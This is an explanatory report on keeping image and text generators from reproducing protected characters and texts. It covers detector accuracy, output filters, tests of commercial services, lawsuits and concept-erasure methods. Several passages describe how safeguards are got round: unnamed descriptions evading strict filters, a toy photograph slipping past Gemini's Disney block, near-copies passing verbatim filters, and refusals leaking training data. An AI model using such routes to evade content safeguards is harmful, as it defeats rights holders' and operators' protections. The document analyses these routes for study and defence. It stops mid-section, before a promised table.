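One option is an image classifier. The company trains a small network on many pictures of Mario and many of other people, including other plumbers with moustaches. The network gives each new picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show Mario. Scoring is fast, but every new character needs a new set of training pictures, and the classifier may fail on drawing styles that the set doesn't include.

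Another option is similarity search. The company stores the embeddings of some reference pictures of Mario, and the program compares the embedding of each new picture x with all of them:

score(x) = highest similarity between x and any reference picture

To add a character, the company only has to add reference pictures. But many similarity measures were designed to find copies of a particular picture, and they work much less well on characters. In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several measures on ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. For each one, they picked one infringing and one harmless picture from each of three image models, for a total of 60 cartoon pictures and 60 artwork pictures.

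A common measure called SSCD, which can match a picture with an altered copy of itself, was right about 90 per cent of the artwork pictures but only 58 per cent of the cartoon pictures, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The cartoon errors can be worked out from this accuracy and the paper's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. SSCD caught all 30 infringing cartoon pictures but also flagged 25 of the 30 harmless ones. A new picture of Mickey Mouse may have a different pose and background from every reference picture, so a threshold low enough to catch him also catches many other cartoon animals.

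The third option is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. CopyJudge uses one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to imitate a test from American copyright cases about software:

1. The model breaks the new picture and the protected one down into elements such as composition, colours and theme.
2. It removes the elements that copyright doesn't protect, such as common patterns.
3. Three copies of the model score the similarity of what remains from 0 to 1. They read one another's scores and reasons and can revise their own, for up to five rounds.
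4. Another copy combines their answers into a final score, which the program compares with the threshold.

CopyJudge was right about 55 of the 60 cartoon pictures, and its five errors were all infringing pictures that it missed. This is a large improvement, but the test was small and used hand-picked examples, which are probably clearer than the average picture. In a larger test, on 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had rated for similarity, its accuracy was 76 per cent. Its F1 score in that test implies almost two errors for every infringing pair it correctly identified. CopyJudge is also slow, since a single comparison can take more than a dozen calls to a large model. That may be acceptable for a disputed picture, but checking every picture a service makes this way would be expensive.

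### A million pictures

Suppose a service makes a million pictures, and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, show a protected character. A detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other pictures. It therefore blocks 9,500 pictures of the character and lets 500 through. It also blocks 9,900 of the 990,000 pictures without the character. More than half of the blocked pictures do not show the character, even though the detector classifies about 99 per cent of all the pictures correctly.

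The filter is still useful, because only about 0.05 per cent of the pictures users see contain the character, down from 1 per cent.

The company can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The table shows the same detector at three settings. The figures for the high and low settings are based on the assumption that the scores for each group of pictures follow a bell curve of the same width.

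| Threshold | Share of character pictures caught | Character pictures shown | Innocent pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 81% | 1,900 | 990 |
| Middle | 95% | 500 | 9,900 |
| Low | 99% | 100 | 49,500 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks about six more innocent pictures for each extra character picture caught. Lowering it from middle to low blocks 99 more innocent pictures for each extra one caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the company weighs showing an infringing picture against frustrating a customer.

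When the input filter works well, a larger share of the output filter's refusals are mistakes. If the input filter stops most requests for the character, perhaps only 0.1 per cent of the million pictures will show him. At the middle threshold, the output filter then blocks 950 of these 1,000 pictures and 9,990 pictures that do not show him, so more than nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes.

A low miss rate also gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If a user generates 20 pictures of Mario and the detector has a 5 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. At the low threshold, where the miss rate is 1 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent.

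This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they often won't be. Twenty pictures from the same prompt may look much alike, so the detector may catch them all, or miss most of them if they share a style it handles badly. Over many users, a detector with a 5 per cent miss rate still lets through an average of about 500 of every 10,000 character pictures, whether or not its errors are independent.

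### Lookalikes

Real detectors can do much worse than the one in the example, especially on pictures that resemble a character without showing him. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven vision-language models on Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario. The researchers collected 200 pictures for each character, some showing him and some showing lookalikes. They made the lookalikes by describing the character in the prompt and putting his name in the negative prompt. A panel of ten people decided the doubtful cases.

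Without labelled examples, the models flagged 75 to 100 per cent of the pictures that showed Spider-Man, but only 40 to 45 per cent of the pictures they flagged showed him. Since he was in 41 per cent of the set, a detector that flagged every picture would have done about as well. For Mario, 63 to 75 per cent of the flags were correct, in a set where 64 per cent of the pictures showed him. Giving the models labelled examples raised the share of correct flags for Spider-Man to between 48 and 58 per cent.

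The researchers asked one model, GPT-4o mini, to explain some of its false alarms. Its explanations included a hat, moustache, overalls and gloves for a Mario lookalike, and a web-slinging pose for a Spider-Man lookalike. The researchers conclude that the models rely on particular features instead of judging the whole figure. The error rates support this conclusion better than the explanations, which are weak evidence because the researchers asked for a plausible reason why the picture was a violation.

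Newer models have not solved the problem. Hoag and colleagues needed a detector for their study of image services, so they tested 14 openly available vision-language models on 14,809 pictures. The pictures came from web searches and an image generator, and covered 201 characters, celebrities and logos. The best model had an accuracy of 67.7 per cent and an F1 score of 71.3 per cent. These figures imply that it caught about 86 per cent of the pictures it should have flagged, and wrongly flagged about 48 per cent of the others. In the example above, that would mean wrongly blocking around 480,000 pictures.

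An ordinary service would probably have far fewer false alarms, because many of its pictures are of things like landscapes and dogs, while the harmless pictures in this test came from searches and prompts for protected material. Some of the alarms counted as false may also have been correct. People had labelled each picture for one character, celebrity or logo, but the model had to look for any of them. If a search for Batman returned a picture of Superman, flagging it could therefore have counted as an error.

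### Why nobody can program the boundary exactly

Even a detector that always recognised Spider-Man would not reliably identify copyright infringement. American courts ask whether a picture is "substantially similar" to the protected expression in a work, and Bogen and colleagues stress that no formula for this applies across different works and genres. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem for some works but not others. A method that suppresses pictures similar to one image of Mickey Mouse may fail to suppress pictures similar to another.

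A single threshold for all works is therefore hard to justify, because a product photograph with only thin protection needs a much higher threshold than a distinctive character does.

Some pictures that clearly show a character are lawful. A parody of Spider-Man has to be recognisable to work as a parody, and a family may want a picture of a child in a Spider-Man costume for a party invitation. Mickey Mouse as he appeared in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has been out of copyright in the United States since 2024, while some later versions are still protected. A filter for Mickey would have to tell these versions apart by details of the drawing.

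The picture often lacks the information a filter needs. Whether a use is fair can depend on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, and the service usually doesn't know what the user will do with the picture. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone who makes a picture of Mickey and keeps it private is unlikely to be held liable. CopyJudge removes unprotected elements before it compares two pictures, but its final score measures only similarity. In practice, a company has to block recognisable pictures of a character, even though some of them are lawful.

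### The filter has to contain the character

Bogen and colleagues argue that a company might be unable to clear its whole system of information about Spider-Man, even if it removed every example of him from the generative model, because an output filter has to recognise him. A filter that uses similarity search stores this information as reference pictures or their embeddings, while a vision-language judge holds it in the weights of a second large model. Privacy law raises the same difficulty, since a company may have to keep a person's details to stop its model from revealing them.

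A small classifier used to filter output can recognise Spider-Man but cannot draw him, so a rights holder who objects only to infringing pictures may have no reason to object to it. But a rights holder who objects to the company copying pictures of Spider-Man for training may also object to the classifier, because building it may require more copying.

The filter's records can also show whether the model can still draw the character. If the model could no longer draw Spider-Man, the filter would have almost no pictures of him to block. Each correct block is evidence that the model can still draw him, although the user sees only results without him. Someone testing the service from outside cannot see these records.

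### Blocking copied text

The simplest output filter for text looks for exact matches with protected passages. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) examines how well this kind of filter works.

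A stricter version, called MemFree, works while the model is writing. Before adding a token, it checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks another. Searching 800 gigabytes of training text for every token would take too long, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact table of fingerprints. The filter never misses a sequence stored in it, but it occasionally reports a match for one that isn't. The table takes up only 1.6 gigabytes because it stores only sequences that recurred in the training data.

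MemFree prevented exact copies of the stored sequences but let near-copies through. When it blocked one token, the model could substitute a synonym or change the punctuation and then continue the memorised passage. Copilot's filter also let through memorised text with small differences in spelling, capital letters or spacing. In unfiltered models, counting close matches as well as exact ones increased the measured amount of memorised text by up to a factor of two, although Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure of closeness is imprecise.

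*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further with a system called BloomScrub. After the model writes its answer, a Bloom filter finds passages of at least 25 characters that match a collection of protected texts. The matching ignores spacing, punctuation and capitalization, so it also catches some of the simplest near-copies. If any match exceeds a set limit, such as 50 or 100 characters, a language model rewrites the answer to avoid the matching passages, and the program checks it again. If a match over the limit remains after several attempts, the service refuses to answer. This guarantees that the user never sees an exact quotation from the collection longer than the limit.

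They tested it by giving a model the beginnings of news articles and comparing its continuations with the original text. The table shows the longest match in characters for each of two sets of articles.

| Method | NewsSpan | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 575 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

BloomScrub hardly affected the model's ability to answer factual questions about the articles. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage over machine unlearning, because copyright does not protect facts and a model should be able to repeat them. The company can also protect more texts by adding them to the Bloom filter, without access to the model's weights.

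This does little to suppress Harry Potter as a character. The filter can stop the model from reciting a chapter, but a new scene at Hogwarts may contain no long quotation. The rewriting also tends to keep names that have no substitute, so a rewritten chapter could still be about Harry, Ron and Hermione. A filter for the character would have to judge the people, relationships and setting, which raises the same problems as judging a picture.

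Exact matching can also underestimate copying in the ordinary sense. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports recent findings that a model can sometimes produce a nearly word-for-word copy of a work even when researchers cannot extract an exact one.

Some newer methods change how the model generates text instead of checking the finished answer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses two models and builds on a mathematical standard from 2023 that limits how far a model's output probabilities may differ from those of a model that never had access to the protected work. It works during generation partly to avoid the expense of retraining large models.

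Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) object in *SCOPE* that filters based on wording can miss paraphrases. Their method finds patterns in the model's hidden states that are associated with copyrighted text, and restricts them while the model writes. Like a negative prompt, it relies on what the model has learned, so its success is not evidence that the model has lost the material.

### A theoretical limit

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that output filters cannot always work. They show that for any language model, there could be another model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's outputs, even if the filter uses more computing time than the model itself.

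The proof depends on several assumptions, including the existence of a kind of cryptographic puzzle that nobody can solve without a minimum amount of computation. The second model is also specially constructed, and the proof does not show that ordinary models behave like it. The definition of harm is part of the construction too, and the filter cannot directly check whether an output meets it. A complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients would be an example of harm that is hard to see.

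Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Mario is much closer to that case, since most people who know him can identify him at a glance. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model and every kind of harm, but it gives no reason to expect a filter for Mario to fail. Lookalikes and parody are difficult because detectors are imperfect and legal boundaries are unclear, which are problems the theorem does not address.

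### What a refusal reveals

A filter can also leak information through its refusals. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data. If a filter blocks only passages that appear in that data, a refusal shows that the blocked passage was there. The researchers used this to find the cutoff date of Copilot's training data. They also showed that such a filter can expose secret keys in the training data even if the model never memorised them.

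A refusal can reveal what a company is blocking. The risk is small for a famous character like Mario, because everyone can guess that he is blocked. It would be greater if a film studio supplied reference pictures of an unannounced character, because someone who happened to describe a similar figure could learn from the refusal that the company was protecting something like it.

A refusal is less informative about the model itself. Hoag and colleagues could often tell from a service's error codes that a content filter had stopped a request, but not exactly how. An input filter would have blocked a request for Mario before it reached the image model, while an output filter may have blocked a picture of him that the model had already drawn.

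## How often commercial services still produce protected characters

Outsiders can measure how a commercial service performs as a whole by sending requests and counting how many produce the character. The service usually combines several checks, and outsiders cannot switch one off to see what the others do. Hoag and colleagues tested 14 image models this way in March 2026. They ran three open models on their own machines, outside any commercial service, and reached the other eleven through companies' interfaces for software developers.

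### Nine prompts for each name

The test covers 201 names: 116 fictional characters, 46 celebrities and 39 company logos. The characters are comic-book superheroes and villains, cartoon and manga characters, and video-game characters. Each name has nine prompts, most of them written by a language model:

- one direct prompt, such as "A depiction of Wonder Woman (comic superhero/villain - DC Comics)"
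- two diluted prompts, which add a description of up to 60 words to the direct prompt, because extra detail can distract a filter
- two lists of up to 50 keywords, without the name
- four descriptions without the name, two of up to 30 words and two of up to 60

Only a third of the 1,809 prompts therefore contain a name. The others rely on indirect anchors.

The table gives the percentage of all prompts that ended in a refusal, a picture with recognisable protected material, or a picture without any. A vision-language model judged the pictures, and the last column is 100% minus the other two.

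| Model | Refused | Recognisable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 0 | 34 | 66 |
| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0 | 44 | 56 |
| Stable Image Ultra (Stability AI) | 1 | 38 | 61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1 | 41 | 58 |
| Stable Image Core (Stability AI) | 1 | 42 | 57 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5 | 49 | 46 |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6 | 44 | 50 |
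| Nano Banana (Google) | 11 | 45 | 44 |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11 | 18 | 71 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16 | 40 | 44 |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37 | 14 | 49 |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50 | 17 | 33 |

### Why a refusal rate is not a leak rate

Nano Banana and DALL·E 3 each refused 11 per cent of the prompts, but Nano Banana produced recognisable material more than twice as often. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, which can avoid a character without a refusal. This may explain the gap, although the two models also differ in what they can draw.

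A service that refuses many prompts can also still leak protected material. Titan refused half of the prompts, but about a third of the pictures it did return contained recognisable material, the same share as for FLUX, which refused nothing. The comparison is a little unfair to Titan, because its filters blocked most of the prompts with characters' names and let through nearly all the prompts for logos.

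A refusal rate also doesn't show how well a filter distinguishes protected characters from other subjects. Every prompt in the test was aimed at something protected, so a service that refused any request for a person in a cape would have scored well. Measuring how much a filter harms concepts it should leave available would require a second set of prompts, for subjects such as generic superheroes and plumbers.

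### With and without the name

Across all 14 models, prompts that named the character produced recognisable material about 50 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 to 28 per cent for prompts that didn't. The services refused only 7 to 8 per cent of the prompts without a name. They refused 12 per cent of prompts on average overall, which implies that they refused about 21 per cent of those with a name.

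These averages combine two very different kinds of service. Runway's Gen-4 and the two Amazon models refused about 80 per cent of direct prompts, including nearly every request for a character or celebrity. Most of the prompts they accepted were for logos. Leaving out the name got more character and celebrity requests past the filters, but adding a long description to the name did not. Given 60-word descriptions of superheroes or villains without their names, Gen-4 refused 18 per cent and produced recognisable material for 43 per cent. FLUX, which has no filter, produced recognisable material for 59 per cent. Amazon's Titan refused 66 per cent of the same prompts and produced recognisable material for 17 per cent.

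On most services, typing a character's name is more likely to produce the character than describing it. On the strictest services, the name almost always fails, but a description sometimes works.

Hoag and colleagues infer that the strict services probably combine a list of names with a classifier that checks the pictures. Titan seems to check more than names, since it refused 29 per cent of the 30-word descriptions and 42 per cent of the 60-word ones. A longer description gives any filter more to recognise, whether the filter checks the prompt or the resulting picture, which looks more like the character.

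For Wonder Woman, Hoag and colleagues gave each of the 14 models four prompts, two with her name and two without. The models refused 15 of the 56 attempts, and 40 of the other 41 produced a recognisable Wonder Woman, according to the judge. One prompt gave her golden hair, although hers is black, but the tiara, the lasso and the word "Amazonian" were apparently enough to produce her anyway.

Descriptions produced celebrities much less often, at about 8 per cent on average. The descriptions may have been too general. The one for the actor Daniel Craig mentions short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline, which would fit thousands of men. Companies may also have taken more care with real faces, which raise privacy concerns too. The three strict services protected logos least, refusing only 1 to 2 per cent of the prompts for them.

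More popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, but services refused them only 1.2 times as often. Part of the difference in appearances may come from the judge, which is more likely to recognise famous characters.

### How far to trust the percentages

The study's main weakness is that it judged the pictures with the same detector that wrongly flagged about 48 per cent of the harmless pictures in its own trial. The rate of false alarms must have been lower here, because otherwise a model that refused nothing and never drew anything protected would have scored about 48 per cent, and 13 of the 14 models scored less than that. Nobody labelled these pictures by hand, so the actual rate is unknown.

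The differences between services are more reliable than the percentages, because every service was given the same prompts and scored by the same judge. The gap between Imagen 4, at 49 per cent, and Nova Canvas, at 14 per cent, is too large for the judge's errors alone to explain. The three-point gap between Nova Canvas and Titan could easily reflect no real difference.

The prompts may have made the services look stricter than they are in daily use. A filter may react to a label such as "DC Comics" in brackets after a name, which most people don't add. A language model that screens requests may also recognise descriptions written by another language model more easily than a customer's own words.

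In VN.ai's test of October 2026, all 15 models drew a protected character at least once without being given the name. This measure is less informative because even a service that rarely produces protected characters will probably produce one if given enough prompts. The result alone therefore cannot distinguish careful services from careless ones.

VN.ai also ranked the models, and Midjourney v8.1 reproduced the studios' characters most often, according to Фильм Про's summary of a report in the Hollywood trade paper Deadline. VN.ai separately counted "brand safety" failures, in which a model puts a known character into a scene involving, for example, violence or drug use. Midjourney did this for 37 per cent of text prompts, and the Chinese model MiniMax H3 did it in 55 per cent of cases when making a video from a supplied picture. VN.ai's business is checking generative AI for copyright infringement,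 so it has a commercial interest in finding that the problem is widespread.

### Google blocks Disney

Google's dispute with Disney shows how quickly a service's behaviour can change under legal pressure. In a 32-page letter to Google in December 2025, Disney called the company's models a "virtual vending machine" for Disney's characters. According to TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters*, Disney demanded that Google stop producing the characters, stop training on Disney's works and build systems to prevent future use. ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* (2026) adds that Disney accused Google of failing to install adequate technology against infringement. Google replied that it trains on public data from the open web and already gives rights holders several controls.

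Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Gemini still drew Disney characters on 13 and 23 December. After the block began in February, Gemini answered such requests with a message that it could not generate the image "due to concerns from third-party content providers".

Reporters who tested Gemini's block on Disney characters got different results. Android Authority found that Gemini refused both explicit and subtle requests for anything Disney owns, but still drew Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and NBCUniversal. Haughton, in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, got refusals for Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana, but Gemini still drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck at Disney's theme parks. Google may have introduced the block in stages, or the two sites may have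 worded their requests differently. Both tests were informal and too small to give a rate.

Google appears to have changed the guardrails rather than the model. It had blocked one company's characters but not another's, and uploading a photograph of a Buzz Lightyear toy still got round the block. If Google had retrained the model to remove Buzz Lightyear, the photograph would probably have helped less, although it does supply much of his appearance.

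A service's guardrails can also reflect its contracts. In the same week as the letter, Disney announced a three-year deal that allowed OpenAI to generate more than 250 of its characters. One service could therefore have permission to generate Elsa while another refused to, regardless of what their models had learned about her.

Hoag and colleagues ran their test a month after Google's block, and Nano Banana still produced recognisable material for 45 per cent of the prompts. They used Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, while the reporters used the Gemini app, and only some of the names belong to Disney. The block may therefore still have been working, but the figure shows that Google had not extended comparable protection to everything else on the list.

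### ByteDance reaches an agreement

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Within days, several Hollywood studios sent it warnings, including Sony, whose AI division ran the March test. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent a cease-and-desist letter. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes it as the association's first to a major AI company.

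The Motion Picture Association (MPA) and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. According to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), it sets out a shared framework for maintaining "strong guardrails" on Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image model. It also covers the products that use them, including TikTok and the video editor CapCut. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said the two sides would keep strengthening the guardrails.

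The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* reports that neither side has said what the guardrails are. The studios had also complained that ByteDance trained on their films without permission, and the agreement does much less to address that complaint. It is not a licence, so it is not clear that the studios are being paid for past training.

The strictest services in the March test refused almost every request that named Iron Man. For such requests, the article may be right that output filters are "the easy part" and that getting a model to decline to draw him is a solvable engineering problem. The results for requests that described a character without naming it make this doubtful as a general claim. VN.ai found that Seedance 2.5, a newer version, had improved noticeably since the studios' letters, but it also drew a protected character at least once when the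 prompt didn't include the name.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a California federal court in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued in September. Disney and Universal offered pictures of Darth Vader and Bart Simpson as evidence. Their complaint also alleges that Midjourney already had technical measures against violent and nude images and could have used similar ones to protect characters, but chose not to. They argue that the lack of such measures helps show that the infringement was deliberate.

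Midjourney's main defence is that training on pictures of protected characters is fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence. Fair use depends partly on harm to the studios' market, so Midjourney has requested information about how the studios use generative AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests.

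The order covered only AI use that led to pictures and videos for consumers, and Midjourney asked the court to lift this limit. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, Midjourney argues that if studios train their own models for storyboards or film ideas, this would show that training on unlicensed works is normal in the industry. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, had earlier called the requests a fishing expedition. He said the studios wanted only to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not to stop the technology or close the company.

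A second argument concerns who is responsible when a customer types "Darth Vader". In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers for their customers' infringements, and Midjourney cited that ruling to try to narrow the case. The studios replied in August that a company can still be liable if it intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A company that uses guardrails to try to block a character could more easily deny that it promotes copying him.

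On 29 September 2026 the magistrate judge, A. Joel Richlin, approved an agreement on how Midjourney will hand over its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the company must copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. The two sides were therefore still exchanging evidence. The studios will be able to search the training material directly for their characters, which they cannot do with any number of test prompts.

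### Whether clean outputs are enough in law

Even if Midjourney blocked every protected character, the claim about training would remain, and the claim that the model itself is an illegal copy might too. Two European courts considered that second question within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached different answers.

The High Court in London ruled first, on 4 November, in the photograph agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, and its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. This left the main copyright case with only the argument that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

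Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy under British law. But she held that an infringing copy must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work, and that the weights of Stable Diffusion never had. Training had changed the weights without storing the photographs in them. Getty won only a narrow trade-mark claim, over pictures from early versions of the model that reproduced Getty's watermark.

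On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that this alone was legally a reproduction, even though the words were spread across the weights as probabilities. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers analysis, not lasting copies inside a model. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the answers.

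The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The London court interpreted a British rule about importing infringing copies, and Getty had not argued that the weights stored its photographs. The Munich court applied the European right of reproduction to nine sets of lyrics that the models could output. A court could accept both findings of fact, because a model may memorise a famous song but retain no copy of an ordinary photograph.

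The London and Munich rulings give companies different reasons to install a filter. In London, blocking the prompts was enough to end the dispute about outputs, and the model was lawful. Under the Munich ruling, a company with a filter would still infringe, but the copy in the weights would be harder to prove, because GEMA's evidence consisted of ChatGPT's output. A rights holder facing a well-filtered service would need access to the training data, as the studios have now obtained from Midjourney, or to the model without its guardrails.

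Neither court had to decide about a fictional character. To cover one, GEMA's argument would have to extend from a particular text to a concept, and a court might instead find that a model that can draw Mario in any pose has learned what he looks like. Neither judgment was final when it was given. OpenAI said it disagreed with the Munich ruling and was considering its next steps, and in December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy without storing the works.

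## Editing an image model so that it no longer draws the character

Anyone who downloads an open model such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX gets it without the company's filters. A company that publishes its weights, or doesn't want to rely on filters alone, can try to change the model so that it no longer draws Mario. Researchers call this "concept erasure". It modifies the finished model, because retraining an image generator after every complaint would cost too much.

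Most experiments on concept erasure still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022, and they erase painters, celebrities and nudity more often than characters. The results show how the methods work, but the rates could be quite different for Mario on a current model.

### Training the model to steer away from a name

Two early methods set the pattern for this research. Newer methods outperform both, but researchers still use them as standards of comparison. Rohit Gandikota and three co-authors published the first, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023. It trains the generator to respond to a character's name by moving away from the character. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give the training target, which in simplified notation is:

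target = e(x, t) − k × [e(x, c, t) − e(x, t)]

Here x is a partly noisy picture, t is the step in the denoising process, c is the prompt to erase, such as "Mario", and k sets the strength. A frozen copy of the original model makes all the predictions in the target. The first term, e(x, t), is the noise it predicts without a prompt. The bracket is the change in that prediction when the prompt is "Mario". Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this change to pull the picture towards Mario, but the target subtracts it. Training then adjusts the weights of a second copy to bring its prediction for "Mario" as close as possible to the target.

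In the toy example for negative prompts, the original model predicted 0.7 and 0.9 for "Mario", and 0.2 and 0.1 without text. With k = 1, the targets are:

- man in work clothes: 0.2 − (0.7 − 0.2) = −0.3
- Mario's face and cap: 0.1 − (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.7

If the edited model meets these targets and its predictions without text stay the same, guidance with w = 3 gives −1.3 and −2.3 for the prompt "Mario", compared with 1.7 and 2.5 from the original model. ESD therefore builds something like a negative prompt into the weights, and it has the same side effect of removing the man in work clothes along with Mario. Calculating the targets during training also requires the original model's knowledge of Mario.

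The target includes only the prompt c, so it does not specify the response to "videogame, plumber". The same weights process both prompts, so training on one usually changes the response to the other, by an amount nobody chooses. Li and colleagues measured this effect after erasing the word "nudity" with ESD. The model's predictions for "naked" also changed considerably, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less. About 20 per cent of ordinary prompts that had produced nudity before the edit still did. Erasing "Mario" could likewise affect "Super Mario" while more distant indirect anchors still produce the character.

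Many later methods add a second term to the training, which penalises changes in the model's predictions for a set of retained concepts.

### Sending the name to a substitute

The second founding method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), came from Gandikota and another group of co-authors in 2024. It calculates the new weights directly instead of training the model step by step. It changes only certain matrices in the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt enter the picture. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, set out the calculation. If W is one of these matrices, UCE looks for the change Δ that minimises:

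|(W + Δ)C₁ − WC\*|² + |(W + Δ)C₀ − WC₀|²

C₁ contains the text embeddings to erase, C\* contains their substitutes, and C₀ contains the embeddings of retained concepts. The first term is small when the new matrix's output for "Mario" is close to the old matrix's output for the substitute, for example "man". The second is small when the two matrices give similar outputs for the retained concepts.

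This is a least-squares problem, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step, provided that the matrix in the last bracket has an inverse:

W + Δ = W(C\*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)(C₁C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The ᵀ means that the rows and columns of a matrix are swapped. Solving an equation is much faster than training. Sun and colleagues' own method, which also solves an equation directly, can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

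Related characters have overlapping embeddings, which makes it hard to erase one without affecting the others. Suppose that an embedding had only two numbers, one for "plumber" and one for "Nintendo character", and that W left them unchanged. "Plumber" would be (1, 0), "Mario" (1, 1) and "Luigi" (1, 0.9). To turn Mario into an ordinary plumber without changing "plumber", the new matrix has to set the second number to zero, which turns Luigi into an ordinary plumber too. If the company adds Luigi to the retained concepts, no matrix can satisfy all three requirements, and the calculation produces a compromise that partly keeps Mario and partly damages Luigi. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to separate Mario from Luigi, but erasing many characters uses up some of that room.

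Sun and colleagues argue that adding Δ to the weights also causes unnecessary damage. In a small experiment with the prompt "cat", halving the size of the weights hardly affected the picture. Rotating them all together changed the cat, while rotating them separately badly degraded the whole image. Their method therefore applies one shared rotation to each layer, which changes how the model interprets a prompt but keeps the angles between the weights the same.

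### Erasing Snoopy and keeping Mickey

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) addresses overlapping characters with a method called CARE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. During generation, CARE changes the values in the cross-attention layers, which are the numbers that supply the visual features for each word.

CARE builds on an older method, AdaVD, which records the value t for "Snoopy" and subtracts whatever points in the same direction from the values of later prompts. But t also contains features that Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters, so AdaVD can remove those as well. CARE first records the values of a few retained concepts, six by default, and uses them to calculate a different direction:

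d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

B contains the values of the M retained concepts, one in each row, and I is the identity matrix, which would leave t unchanged. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of t that are prominent in the retained concepts and leaves more of what is peculiar to Snoopy. The program then changes each value v in the prompt:

new v = v − g × [(d · v) / (d · d)] × d

The factor g is close to zero unless v resembles the recorded value for Snoopy. A very large value of the setting γ gives the same result as AdaVD. A small γ protects the retained concepts more, but if it is too small, the method stops erasing. In a test on the actor Bruce Lee, the lowest γ left his pictures almost as recognisable to the scoring model as before.

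Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used two scores. One of them, the CLIP score, measures how well a picture matches its prompt. A model called CLIP turns both into embeddings, and the score is their cosine similarity multiplied by 100. A lower score is better for an erased character. Even the unedited model scored only 28.49 for Snoopy, so the score is not the percentage of pictures that show the character.

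The second score, FID, compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, one made with the method and one without. Two identical sets would score 0, so a low FID is good for a retained character. The table gives both scores when CARE erased Snoopy alone and when it erased Snoopy and Mickey together.

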